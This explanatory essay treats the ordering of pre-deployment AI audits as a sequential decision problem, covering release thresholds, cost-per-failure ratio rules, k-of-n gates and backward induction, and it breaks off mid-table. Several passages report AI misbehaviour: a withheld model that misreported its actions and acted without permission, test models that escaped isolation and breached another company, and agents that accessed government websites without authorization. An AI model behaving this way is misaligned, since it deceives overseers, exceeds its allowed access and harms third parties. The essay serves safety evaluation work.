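# Choosing which pre-deployment audits to run before a release decision

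## Setting up the release decision

A pre-deployment audit is any test of an AI model that takes substantial resources and whose result could affect whether the developer releases the model. Developers run many of these tests themselves, while government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as METR run others. The developer then has two basic options. It can release the model, which means deploying it now, or hold it, which means not deploying it now, whether the developer then adds safeguards, trains the model further or drops it.

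Audits take time, money and scarce specialists, and the result of one can change which is worth running next. If a cheap test finds a serious danger, that may be enough to settle the release decision without a more expensive test. If it finds none, the decision may still be open and the second test worth running. Choosing the order of audits and when to stop is a sequential decision problem, similar in structure to a doctor's choice of diagnostic tests or an engineer's search for a fault.

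Many evaluations are not audits in this sense. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by data scientists from universities and companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the example of a test for one debugging skill. The test can help developers repair a coding assistant without determining whether it launches. But rare, damaging failures may be enough to block a launch even when average quality improves.

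### What the audits test

Capability tests measure how much a model could help someone do harm, or what it could do on its own. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year of testing, describes four methods, in roughly increasing order of labour. Question sets take the least labour, because another language model grades the answers against an expert's rubric. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, usually attempting each scenario only once because their time is expensive. Human uplift studies compare people working with the model against people using existing tools such as internet search, but are too slow to run in every domain of concern.

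The risk of misuse depends on both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, which include training to refuse requests and filters on inputs and outputs. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* for testing each model twice, once without safeguards and once as the public would get it. The first test estimates what an attacker could obtain by breaking the safeguards or stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and the second estimates what a customer could obtain from the product.

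Capability and refusal results can each mislead without the other. A model with no dangerous capabilities may be fit for release even if it often fails to refuse harmful requests. A model with dangerous capabilities that refuses reliably may be fit for release through a monitored interface, but not as a download, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A model that can help with something dangerous, and does so when asked, needs stronger safeguards before any deployment. Both tests give only a lower bound on the danger, as Bowen and colleagues stress, because testers can never be sure they have found everything a model can do.

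Alignment audits look for aims or habits in the model itself that its developers did not intend and that it may conceal. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of such tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, pushed ahead on tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times reached for external tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further.

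Outside reviews can use any of these methods, but the reviewers and their incentives are different. Some reviewers test the model, while others read the developer's case for its safety. For example, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reviewers with no financial interest in the company receive a nearly unredacted risk report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. This review is required when the report covers models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. UK AISI thought the science was too new for an independent evaluation to certify any model as safe.

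### How long they take and what they cost

UK AISI's early plan sorted tests into three tiers. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, with some manual work and some red teaming, take one to two weeks. The third tier, with full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks. A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next, so the plan was already a rough rule for ordering audits. Its weakness is that a lighter test may miss a problem that a more intensive test would have found, in which case nobody runs the more intensive test. The institute left this as an open question.

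In practice, testing periods have been short. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the result.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Disclosed window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about one week |
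| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
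| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, recommends at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, an evaluation standard from the same year, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. Only the GPT-5 window was that long, and only counting from METR's first access on July 10 to the release on August 7; the work itself took three weeks. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken significant time.

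The list is not a fair sample, since many developers don't disclose durations. Access seven days before a launch also doesn't mean seven days of testing. Still, it would take many undisclosed month-long audits to change the conclusion that audits are usually short.

Rushing evaluations also makes them worse. In the change log to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, because the extra days let its teams get better performance from the model. It then lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

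Besides taking calendar time, testing and developing safely can interrupt training and use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training while the company attacked and hardened its own research systems. Its largest planned run was still on hold in August 2026 while staff did smaller-scale training and evaluations. The monitoring that OpenAI now requires for evaluations with tools uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors. No single audit accounts for all of these demands, but anyone who adds an audit to the schedule takes on a share of them.

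### The dispute over delay

The public does not have the model while it is being audited. People disagree about how bad that delay is, and their disagreement extends well beyond lost revenue.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* (mid-2026) makes the most developed case against waiting. It focuses on the gap between the models that companies use internally and those that everyone else can see. It argues that if AI systems start doing a company's research, they will shape their own successors, and a misaligned system will have done its damage before any public release. Meanwhile, the delay leaves officials, outside researchers and businesses with an outdated idea of what AI can do, and only a few people have access to the best systems. The essay's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which went into internal use on February 24, 2026 and was still not public four months later.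 The essay tentatively concludes that an early release would have been better.

The same essay acknowledges two arguments for delaying public release. Rival developers can use a released model to speed up their own research, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Delay also probably reduces misuse in the short term. The author still recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too.

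Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi thought a short wait would do little harm, since its predecessor was not yet a month old and everyone could manage without one edition. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed slowing down, while opponents say that the risks are overstated and that restrictions could let China pull ahead.

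These arguments concern delays of different lengths. The argument based on Mythos is about a hold of four months or more. It gives little reason to skip a one-week audit, or even to reject the 20 business days in the EU guidance. But it shows that holding back a safe model can itself harm safety, so a developer cannot assume that holding is the cautious choice.

### Writing the problem down

To compare rules for ordering audits, one needs the problem in numbers. A small invented case will do.

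Suppose a model may have one, both or neither of two independent hazards, each with probability 0.3. Hazard A is a dangerous capability that the safeguards do not contain, the able-and-willing combination of Bowen and colleagues. Hazard B is a hidden harmful objective. A hypothesis is one complete possible state of the model, such as "A present, B absent", so there are four hypotheses. The prior is the set of probabilities the developer assigns to these hypotheses before any audit.

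The losses come next. Holding a safe model loses 1 and releasing a hazardous one loses 9. The two correct decisions lose nothing.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Loss if released | Loss if held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hazard | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0 | 1 |
| A only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 9 | 0 |
| B only | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 9 | 0 |
| Both A and B | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 9 | 0 |

The model is safe only if both hazards are absent, and the probability that at least one is present is 0.51. One of the four hypotheses calls for release and the other three call for holding, so they form two decision classes. A decision class is the set of hypotheses that call for the same single decision, and classes do not overlap. When more than one decision would be acceptable, as when a model could safely go either to the public or to a few trusted testers, the hypotheses instead form decision regions, which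 may overlap.

We assume that hazards A and B are independent to keep the arithmetic short, so a result about A leaves the probability of B at 0.3. In reality, a more capable model might well be better at hiding its aims, in which case finding A should raise our suspicion of B.

Three audits are on the menu, with costs in the same unit as the losses.

| Audit | Reveals | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capability audit | whether A is present | 0.05 |
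| Alignment audit | whether B is present | 0.10 |
| Full review | whether A and whether B is present | 0.45 |

The unit of cost is the loss from holding back a safe model. If that loss were $100 million, the capability audit would cost $5 million and the full review $45 million. The capability audit has to cover the safeguards as well as the raw capability, because hazard A is defined as what gets past the safeguards.

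The outcome vector is the list of results that all three audits would give if someone ran them all. For a model with only hazard A, the capability audit would find A, the alignment audit would come back clear, and the full review would find A present and B absent. When audits are error-free, each hypothesis has exactly one outcome vector. The audits in the running case are error-free until noise is added.

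Real audits do err, by amounts that researchers have begun to measure, and the notation has room for it. The miss rate m is the chance that an audit passes a model that has the hazard. The false-alarm rate f is the chance that it fails a model without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is present after a clean capability audit is

P(A | clean) = 0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7(1 − f)).

If m = 0, this is zero, and a clean result rules out A completely. If m is larger, some suspicion remains. Repeating the audit can reduce it if the noise is independent, meaning drawn afresh in each run, but not if the noise is persistent, as when the test's questions don't cover the dangerous skill.

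The last piece is the policy, a rule that says, after any results so far, which audit to run next or that testing should stop. "Run the capability audit; hold if it finds A; otherwise run the alignment audit, and release only if that is clean too" is a policy. So is "hold at once". Stopping is part of the rule, and once testing stops the developer takes whichever decision has the lower expected loss on the evidence in hand. The score of a policy is

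expected total loss = expected cost of the audits it runs + expected loss from the final decision.

Releasing without any audit has an expected loss of 0.51 × 9 = 4.59, and holding without any audit has an expected loss of 0.49 × 1 = 0.49. Running the full review and acting on it always leads to the right decision, so the only loss is the 0.45 for the review itself. Running all three audits on every model also always leads to the right decision, but the loss from the audits is 0.60, which is worse than holding every model without auditing it.

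The comparison slightly disadvantages the full review, because that review duplicates the other two audits. But real audits overlap in the same way, as when a developer, a government institute and a contractor all test for the same danger. One can check every sensible policy by hand with three audits but not with thirty, so the practical aim with thirty is a near-optimal policy, whose expected cost is at most a stated factor times that of the best possible policy.

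### The release threshold

When testing stops, the developer holds some probability p that the model is hazardous. Write L_hold for the loss from holding a safe model and L_release for the loss from releasing a hazardous one. Releasing goes wrong only if the model is hazardous, so its expected loss is p × L_release. Holding goes wrong only if the model is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_hold. Release is the better choice when

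p × L_release < (1 − p) × L_hold.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (L_hold + L_release) < L_hold, and therefore

release if p < L_hold / (L_hold + L_release).

The right-hand side is the release threshold, which in the running case is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. Before any audit, p is 0.51, and after the developer rules out A alone, it is 0.3. Both values are well above the threshold. The developer releases the model only after ruling out both hazards, which brings p to zero.

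The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If holding a safe model lost 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be 2/11, or about 0.18, and nothing in the previous paragraph would change. The loss from holding would have to reach almost 3.9 before the threshold passed 0.3 and a model cleared of one hazard could be released with the other unexamined. People who disagree widely about the loss from delay can therefore still agree about this model, though they will agree less often where the evidence leaves p close to the threshold.

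### How companies word the same decision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies. The release criteria in the policies of the three largest American developers contain no number like 0.1.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this says almost nothing, because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard for any level of danger. The objection is fair, because the phrase implies a threshold without specifying it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, does give a figure for the size of the harm. It covers risks that a model will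 materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That helps to set L_release, but the criterion still requires only that the remaining risk be within "acceptable levels", with safety margins.

One of those margins works rather like a low threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger level when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Testing then has to provide the evidence to clear the model, as in the running case, where the prior is 0.51 and the threshold is 0.1. This gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic noted that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

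Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses an "acceptable level" of risk as its standard, but adds that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, to balance safety with innovation. Anthropic commits to explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Both companies thus weigh something like L_hold, but neither quantifies it. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the current version, Frontier Risk criticizes the decision for still depending on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Without figures, an outsider cannot check whether a company applied the same threshold to successive models.

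Anthropic's standard used to be firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. OpenAI also loosened its standard. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but under its new framework would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

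All three companies now give some weight to what rivals have released. Google DeepMind counts the added risk of a release as low if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. Anthropic requires its board and its oversight trust to approve the risk report when such an argument plays a major role. In the formula, a rival's release raises the threshold by reducing L_release, because part of the harm would happen anyway. But it also reduces L_hold, because users already have a substitute. Which effect is larger depends on the case, and a developer that counts only the first will release too readily.

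European law adds a reporting step to the release decision but sets no numerical threshold. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must submit a safety and security report before release, documenting risks, safeguards and external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Two OpenAI decisions within a month illustrate the criteria. *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. On September 28, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and reporting honestly on its work. OpenAI therefore released a model with a dangerous capability it believed was contained but withheld one over a fault in the model's own conduct, which matches how the running case defines hazards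 A and B. OpenAI did not say where it set the bar, in probability or in expected harm.

### Risk before release

The loss table assigns zero loss to holding back a hazardous model, which may be too low. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes how an unreleased model can cause harm: thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may sabotage research or try to copy itself out while the company uses it internally. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent these harms.

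Models can cause harm while they are being tested. CBS News reports that in the summer of 2026, two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization.

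The frameworks have begun to address risks that arise before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the work by stage: containing models during research, testing alignment and monitoring behaviour during internal use, and guarding against misuse at scale on public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Google DeepMind requires safeguards for high-risk internal use of models that could speed up AI research, but requires safeguards against misuse only on external release. Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models.

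Harm that occurs whether the developer releases or holds the model cancels out of the formula. If a hazardous model does harm h even while held, and L_release already counts all the harm from releasing it, the threshold becomes L_hold / (L_hold + L_release − h). This threshold is higher, so the correction alone makes release look better, but only because the formula includes no third option, such as locking the model away or testing it before staff begin to use it. METR recommends earlier testing. Risk that builds up each week while audits run should be counted against the audits. The running case sets h to zero, which assumes that a held model is well secured and that nobody is using it.

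## Cases that can be solved exactly

Before choosing among approximate rules for ordering audits, a developer should check whether it needs one. For some release problems, a calculator is enough to find the best order. Many others are small enough for a computer to find the best policy by checking every possible state of knowledge. Both methods work for the running case.

### When one failure means hold

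Under the simplest gate, the developer releases a model only if it passes every audit, and holds it at the first failure. Engineers call this a series system, meaning one that works only if every component works. We assume for now that the audits are independent, so passing one doesn't change the model's probability of passing another.

Testing then continues only while every result has been a pass. Since the developer never has to choose the next audit after any other result, they can fix the whole order in advance without doing worse.

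To find the cheapest order, write c for the cost of an audit and q for the probability that the model fails it. Take any order and pick two neighbouring audits in it, X and Y. Suppose testing gets as far as this pair with probability r. If X goes first, the developer pays for X, and pays for Y only if the model passes X. The pair then adds this much to the expected cost:

r × [c_X + (1 − q_X) × c_Y].

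If Y goes first, the pair adds

r × [c_Y + (1 − q_Y) × c_X].

Swapping the two changes nothing else. The audits before them run as they did, and testing gets past the pair with probability r × (1 − q_X) × (1 − q_Y) in either order. So X should go first when q_Y × c_X < q_X × c_Y, which is the same as

c_X / q_X < c_Y / q_Y.

Any order that doesn't follow rising c/q has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair lowers the expected cost. Repeating such swaps leads to the order of rising c/q, so no other order has a lower expected cost. The ratio c/q is an audit's average cost per failure found. For example, an audit that costs 0.05 and fails three models in ten costs about 0.167 per failure.

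In *Sequential testing problem*, a review of the last twenty years of this research, Ünlüyurt (2025) credits the rule to a 1972 paper by Butterworth on fault testing. Tan and Nagarajan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, trace the problem back to quality engineering in 1960.

In the running case, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.3 = 0.167 for the capability audit and 0.10 / 0.3 = 0.333 for the alignment audit. Running the capability audit first costs 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.12 on average, while the reverse order costs 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.135. If holding back a safe model loses $100 million, running the capability audit first saves an average of $1.5 million per model.

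The capability audit costs half as much as the alignment audit, so it should come first as long as hazard B is less than twice as likely as hazard A. If B had a probability above 0.6, the alignment audit should come first instead. This rule is useful because a developer will rarely know either probability well but may be fairly sure that one isn't double the other.

Tan and Nagarajan study how to order the audits to minimize worst-case expected cost when the developer can give only a range for each probability. For the one-failure gate, fewer failures mean more testing, so the worst case occurs when every q is at the bottom of its range, and the developer sorts the audits using those values.

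Practical limits on the order can make the problem much harder. For example, a test of the finished safeguards can't run until they are built. According to Ünlüyurt, an efficient method from 1973 still finds the best order if each audit has to wait for at most one other. With arbitrary prerequisites, the problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the number of audits.

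### Gates that tolerate some failures

A developer may be willing to release a model that fails one of several minor audits. More generally, under a k-of-n gate, the developer releases the model if it passes at least k of n audits. Testing can stop after k passes, or after n − k + 1 failures, because k passes are then impossible. When k equals n, a single failure blocks release.

With these gates, the best next audit can depend on the results so far. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) gives an example in which the model must pass two audits out of three. The costs are 1, 2 and 2, and we can take the pass probabilities as 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. The best policy starts with the first audit. If the model passes, the developer runs the second audit next, because one more pass would settle the result and the model is more likely to pass the second audit than the third. If the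 model fails, the developer runs the third audit next, because one more failure would settle the result. The expected cost is 3 5/6, while the best fixed order has an expected cost of 4.

Ben-Dov (1981), in *Optimal Testing Procedures for Special Structures of Coherent Systems*, gave an efficient exact method for every k-of-n gate with independent tests. Nielsen, Rohwedder and Schewior (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions*, explain why it works. If the developer already knew that the model would be held and only had to prove it, the cheapest way would be to run the audits in increasing order of cost divided by failure probability. The proof would need at least the first n − k + 1 audits in that order. If the developer knew instead that the model would be released, it would order the audits by cost divided by pass probability and need at least the first k. These two groups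 have n + 1 entries in total, but there are only n audits, so at least one audit appears in both. The developer will need that audit whatever the decision, so it can safely run it now and then repeat the reasoning with the remaining audits.

In the three-audit example, the failure list starts with audits one and three, and the pass list starts with audits one and two. Audit one is in both pairs, so it goes first.

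Sometimes a developer cannot choose each audit based on earlier results, perhaps because it has to book outside testers months ahead. Earlier researchers had shown that the best fixed order for a k-of-n gate never costs more than twice as much as the best adaptive policy, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to two. When all audits cost the same, the limit is 3/2. Suppose the model is almost certain to pass 50 audits, almost certain to fail another 50, and equally likely to pass or fail one more, and release requires 51 passes. An adaptive developer runs the uncertain audit first. If the model passes, the developer runs the 50 audits it should pass next, and if it fails, the 50 it should fail. Either way, 51 audits are almost always enough to settle the decision. A developer with a fixed order has to guess which 50 to put first, and needs about 76 audits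 on average.

If the developer instead wants to repair every fault in the models it releases, it has to run all the audits unless the model fails enough of them to be held. The 2011 paper shows that it is again best to run the audits in increasing order of cost divided by failure probability, and that a fixed schedule does as well as one that adapts to earlier results.

Release criteria can also be nested. A developer might require that the model have no hidden harmful objective, and also that it either lack a dangerous capability or have safeguards that contain it. Ünlüyurt reports that exact methods exist for two layers like this when the audits are independent. These methods finish testing one group before moving to the next. With more layers, that approach can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. A 2007 paper on defending systems against attack claimed that a method of this kind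 was optimal for all nested systems, but Ünlüyurt and a colleague published a correction two years later. Developers with complicated release criteria therefore have reason to doubt any simple rule for ordering their audits.

### When audits overlap

The proof of the ratio rule uses the same probability of failing Y whether or not the model has already passed X. If the audits overlap, passing X changes that probability, and the swapping argument no longer works.

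The full review in the running case is an example. The ratio rule places it third because it finds a hazard with probability 0.51, which gives a ratio of 0.45 / 0.51 = 0.88. But a model that has passed the capability and alignment audits cannot fail the full review, so running it would only raise the expected cost, from 0.12 to about 0.34.

One might try to repair the rule by recalculating the failure probabilities after each pass. That would correctly drop the full review, but it doesn't always produce the best order. Suppose a model can have at most one of four faults, with probabilities 0.10, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.10. Three error-free audits cost the same:

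| Audit | Faults it detects | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| P | first and second | 0.22 |
| Q | third and fourth | 0.22 |
| G | second and third | 0.24 |

G has the lowest ratio, so the rule puts it first. But a pass on G doesn't rule out the first and fourth faults, so the developer still needs both P and Q to clear the model. Starting with G takes 1 + 0.76 + 0.66 = 2.42 audits on average. Running P and then Q takes 1 + 0.78 = 1.78, and G is unnecessary because passes on both rule out every fault it could find. Even if company policy requires a pass on all three, running G last takes 2.34, which is still fewer than running it first. Recalculating the ratios doesn't help, because the mistake is in the first choice.

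When audit results can depend on each other in arbitrary ways, finding the cheapest order is NP-complete even for the one-failure gate, according to Ünlüyurt. However, when the model must pass every audit, a known algorithm finds an order that costs at most four times the minimum.

A ratio rule still works for some forms of dependence. Suppose a model has misbehaved and exactly one of its components is to blame. The test results are dependent, because clearing one component makes the others more likely to be at fault. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) shows that testing components in increasing order of cost divided by probability of fault minimizes the expected cost of the search, provided that testing continues until it finds the faulty one.

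Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, solve another case exactly, in which the unknown quantities form a chain and each depends directly only on its neighbours. Successive checkpoints of one training run might roughly fit this description, with the developer choosing which ones to audit. But for networks that branch, even without loops, they prove that choosing the best observations belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be much harder than NP-complete ones. A later section covers another source of dependence, errors that several audits share.

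### Working backwards

When no formula applies, a computer can still find the best policy if there are only a few audits to choose from. The method, backward induction, starts with the situations in which nothing is left to test, finds the best decision in each, and then works back one audit at a time. Each step uses the values already computed for every situation that could follow.

With n pass/fail audits, each audit is unrun, passed or failed, so there are 3^n states of knowledge. Write V(s) for the lowest expected loss that the developer can achieve from state s onward, leaving out what it has already spent. Then V(s) is the smallest of

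- p × L_release, the expected loss from releasing now;
- (1 − p) × L_hold, the expected loss from holding now;
- for each unrun audit, c + P(pass) × V(s after a pass) + P(fail) × V(s after a failure).

Here p is the probability that the model is hazardous, given what the developer knows in state s, and P(pass) and P(fail) are calculated from the same information. The audits don't have to be independent. The developer also doesn't have to assume that testing should continue until the gate is settled, because stopping is an option in every state.

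The running case has three audits, one of them with four possible results, but we don't need to list every combination. Because the audits are error-free, we only need to track whether each of the two hazards is known to be present, known to be absent or unknown, which gives nine states. In four of them, the developer knows whether each hazard is present and decides correctly, so the remaining loss is zero. In two more, the developer has found one hazard and doesn't know about the other. Holding is the right decision either way, so the loss is again zero. The other three states are shown here with the expected loss from each option.

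| What the developer knows | Release | Hold | Capability audit next | Alignment audit next | Full review next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A absent, B unknown | 2.70 | 0.70 | already known | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| B absent, A unknown | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | already known | 0.45 |
| Nothing yet | 4.59 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.135 | 0.45 |

The last row depends on the values of the first two, so those must be solved first. The best option is the alignment audit, at 0.10, if A is ruled out, and the capability audit, at 0.05, if B is ruled out. In the last row, starting with the capability audit has an expected cost of 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.12, where 0.7 is the chance of moving to the first row. Starting with the alignment audit has an expected cost of 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.135.

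The optimum is therefore 0.12, the same figure the ratio rule gave. The calculation also covers stopping early and the full review, which the ratio rule left open. Stopping early is worthwhile here only if the developer has found a hazard, because after one pass even the better decision, to hold, loses 0.70. The full review costs 0.45, almost four times as much as the best policy, though both always lead to the right decision. The review would have to cost less than 0.12 to be worth running first.

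Planning ahead can justify a first audit that seems poor value by itself, if its result makes a later audit more useful. Loxley and Cheung (2021) found such a case in a simulated search, reported in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements*. Planning ahead needed roughly half as many measurements as always taking the most informative one next.

Backward induction is also much faster than comparing policies one by one. With six pass/fail audits, there are more than 16 trillion policies, even counting only those that run all six, but just 729 states. However, the number of states triples with each added audit.

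| Pass/fail audits | States of knowledge |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 |
| 15 | about 14 million |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion |
| 30 | about 206 trillion |

A laptop can solve the problem easily for ten audits and can manage fifteen. For twenty, storing one eight-byte number per state takes about 28 gigabytes, which a large server can hold. For thirty, it would take about 1.6 petabytes. Audits with graded results reach the limit sooner. If each can come back green, amber or red, there are 4^n states, or about a million for ten audits. A developer with a week or two before launch is unlikely to be choosing among more than twenty substantial audits, and with twenty or fewer it should probably compute the best policy rather than approximate it.

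Choosing among many audits can still be easy if they cover few hazards and make no errors. The developer then needs to track only which hypotheses the results have not ruled out. Three hazards, each present or absent, give eight hypotheses, so there are at most 255 possible sets of remaining hypotheses, however many audits are available. This simplification fails when audits are noisy, because a result then makes a hypothesis less likely without ruling it out.

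### Why long menus are hard

No one knows an efficient exact method for handling many audits and many hypotheses, and there is strong reason to think that none exists. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) proved that it is NP-hard to find the procedure that identifies the true hypothesis with the fewest tests on average. Finding the cheapest audit policy is therefore also NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of work have found none.

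Finding a policy that is guaranteed to be close to the best is also hard. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025) explain in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* that it is NP-hard to guarantee a cost within a factor smaller than ln N of the optimum, where N is the number of hypotheses. Ten hazards that can each be present or absent give 1,024 hypotheses, and ln 1,024 is about 7. The theorem concerns the worst menus as N grows, so a developer with ten hazards won't necessarily spend seven times the optimum. But it rules out an efficient method that is guaranteed to stay within, say, 10% of the optimum on every menu. Some simple rules achieve a factor that is a constant multiple of ln N, and the section on edge cutting describes them.

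Choosing between release and hold is in general no easier than identifying the exact hypothesis, even though it requires less information. Suppose the developer is almost certain that a model is safe, but a hazardous release would be so damaging that the developer must first rule out every hazard on a long list. Each audit covers several hazards, and some hazards are covered by more than one audit. The model will almost certainly pass every audit, so the order hardly matters, and the cheapest policy is to run the cheapest set of audits that covers the whole list. This is the set cover problem, which has the same logarithmic barrier. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, note that the proof for identifying hypotheses also starts from set cover.

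The barrier depends on some hypotheses being much more probable than others. Li and colleagues report that when all hypotheses are equally likely, the only known hardness result is for guaranteeing an approximation factor below four. They also prove that, under a standard conjecture about computing time, it is not NP-hard to guarantee a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses. The hypotheses in a release decision will seldom be close to equally likely. For example, if ten independent hazards each have a probability of 0.3, a model is nearly 4,800 times as likely to have none of them as to have all ten.

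## Picking the next audit by its immediate value

When there are too many audits to work out the best policy exactly, the simplest way to pick the next one is to treat each audit as if it were the last. The developer estimates how much each audit's result would improve the release decision if testing stopped there, then runs the audit with the largest estimated improvement. Designers of medical diagnosis programs have used this shortcut since the late 1960s. In the running case, the shortcut costs the developer almost four times as much as the best policy.

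### What a result is worth

A result is worth something only if it could change the decision. To measure how much, start with the expected loss from the better decision on current evidence:

L_now = min(p × L_release, (1 − p) × L_hold).

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much this loss would fall if the developer learned the true hypothesis before deciding:

EVPI = L_now − expected loss when the developer knows the hypothesis.

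In the running case, L_now is the smaller of 4.59 and 0.49, and a developer who knew the hypothesis would lose nothing, so the EVPI is 0.49. No amount of testing can be worth more than that, so running all three audits on every model, at 0.60, cannot be worthwhile.

A single audit usually reveals less than the whole truth. Suppose audit t gives result x with probability P(x), and write L(x) for the expected loss from the better decision after that result. The value of the audit is then

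VoI(t) = L_now − Σ P(x) × L(x),

where the sum runs over all possible results. Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information (EVSI). It is also the myopic value of information, because the formula assumes that the developer decides straight after the audit. It is never negative, since the developer can ignore a result, and it never exceeds the EVPI. Krause and Guestrin trace the idea to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard in decision analysis and to Dennis Lindley's work on the design of experiments ten years earlier.

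### The myopic rule

The rule is a loop:

1. For each audit not yet run, calculate VoI(t) and subtract the cost c(t).
2. If no audit has a positive net value, stop and take the decision with the lower expected loss.
3. Otherwise, run the audit with the highest net value.
4. Update the probabilities with the result and return to step 1.

Some versions divide an audit's value by its cost instead of subtracting the cost, and stop when the best ratio falls below 1. This favours cheap audits, whereas subtracting favours those with a large total gain.

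Step 1 of the loop values each audit as if no other could follow, but step 4 allows more audits, a contradiction that Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*.

That contradiction matters in the running case. The capability audit finds hazard A with probability 0.3, in which case the developer holds the model. With probability 0.7 it finds nothing, but the probability of a hazard is then 0.3, still above the release threshold, so the developer holds the model anyway. The expected loss after the audit is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the same as before the audit. The same arithmetic applies to the alignment audit.

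| Audit | Decision if it finds a hazard | Decision if clean | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
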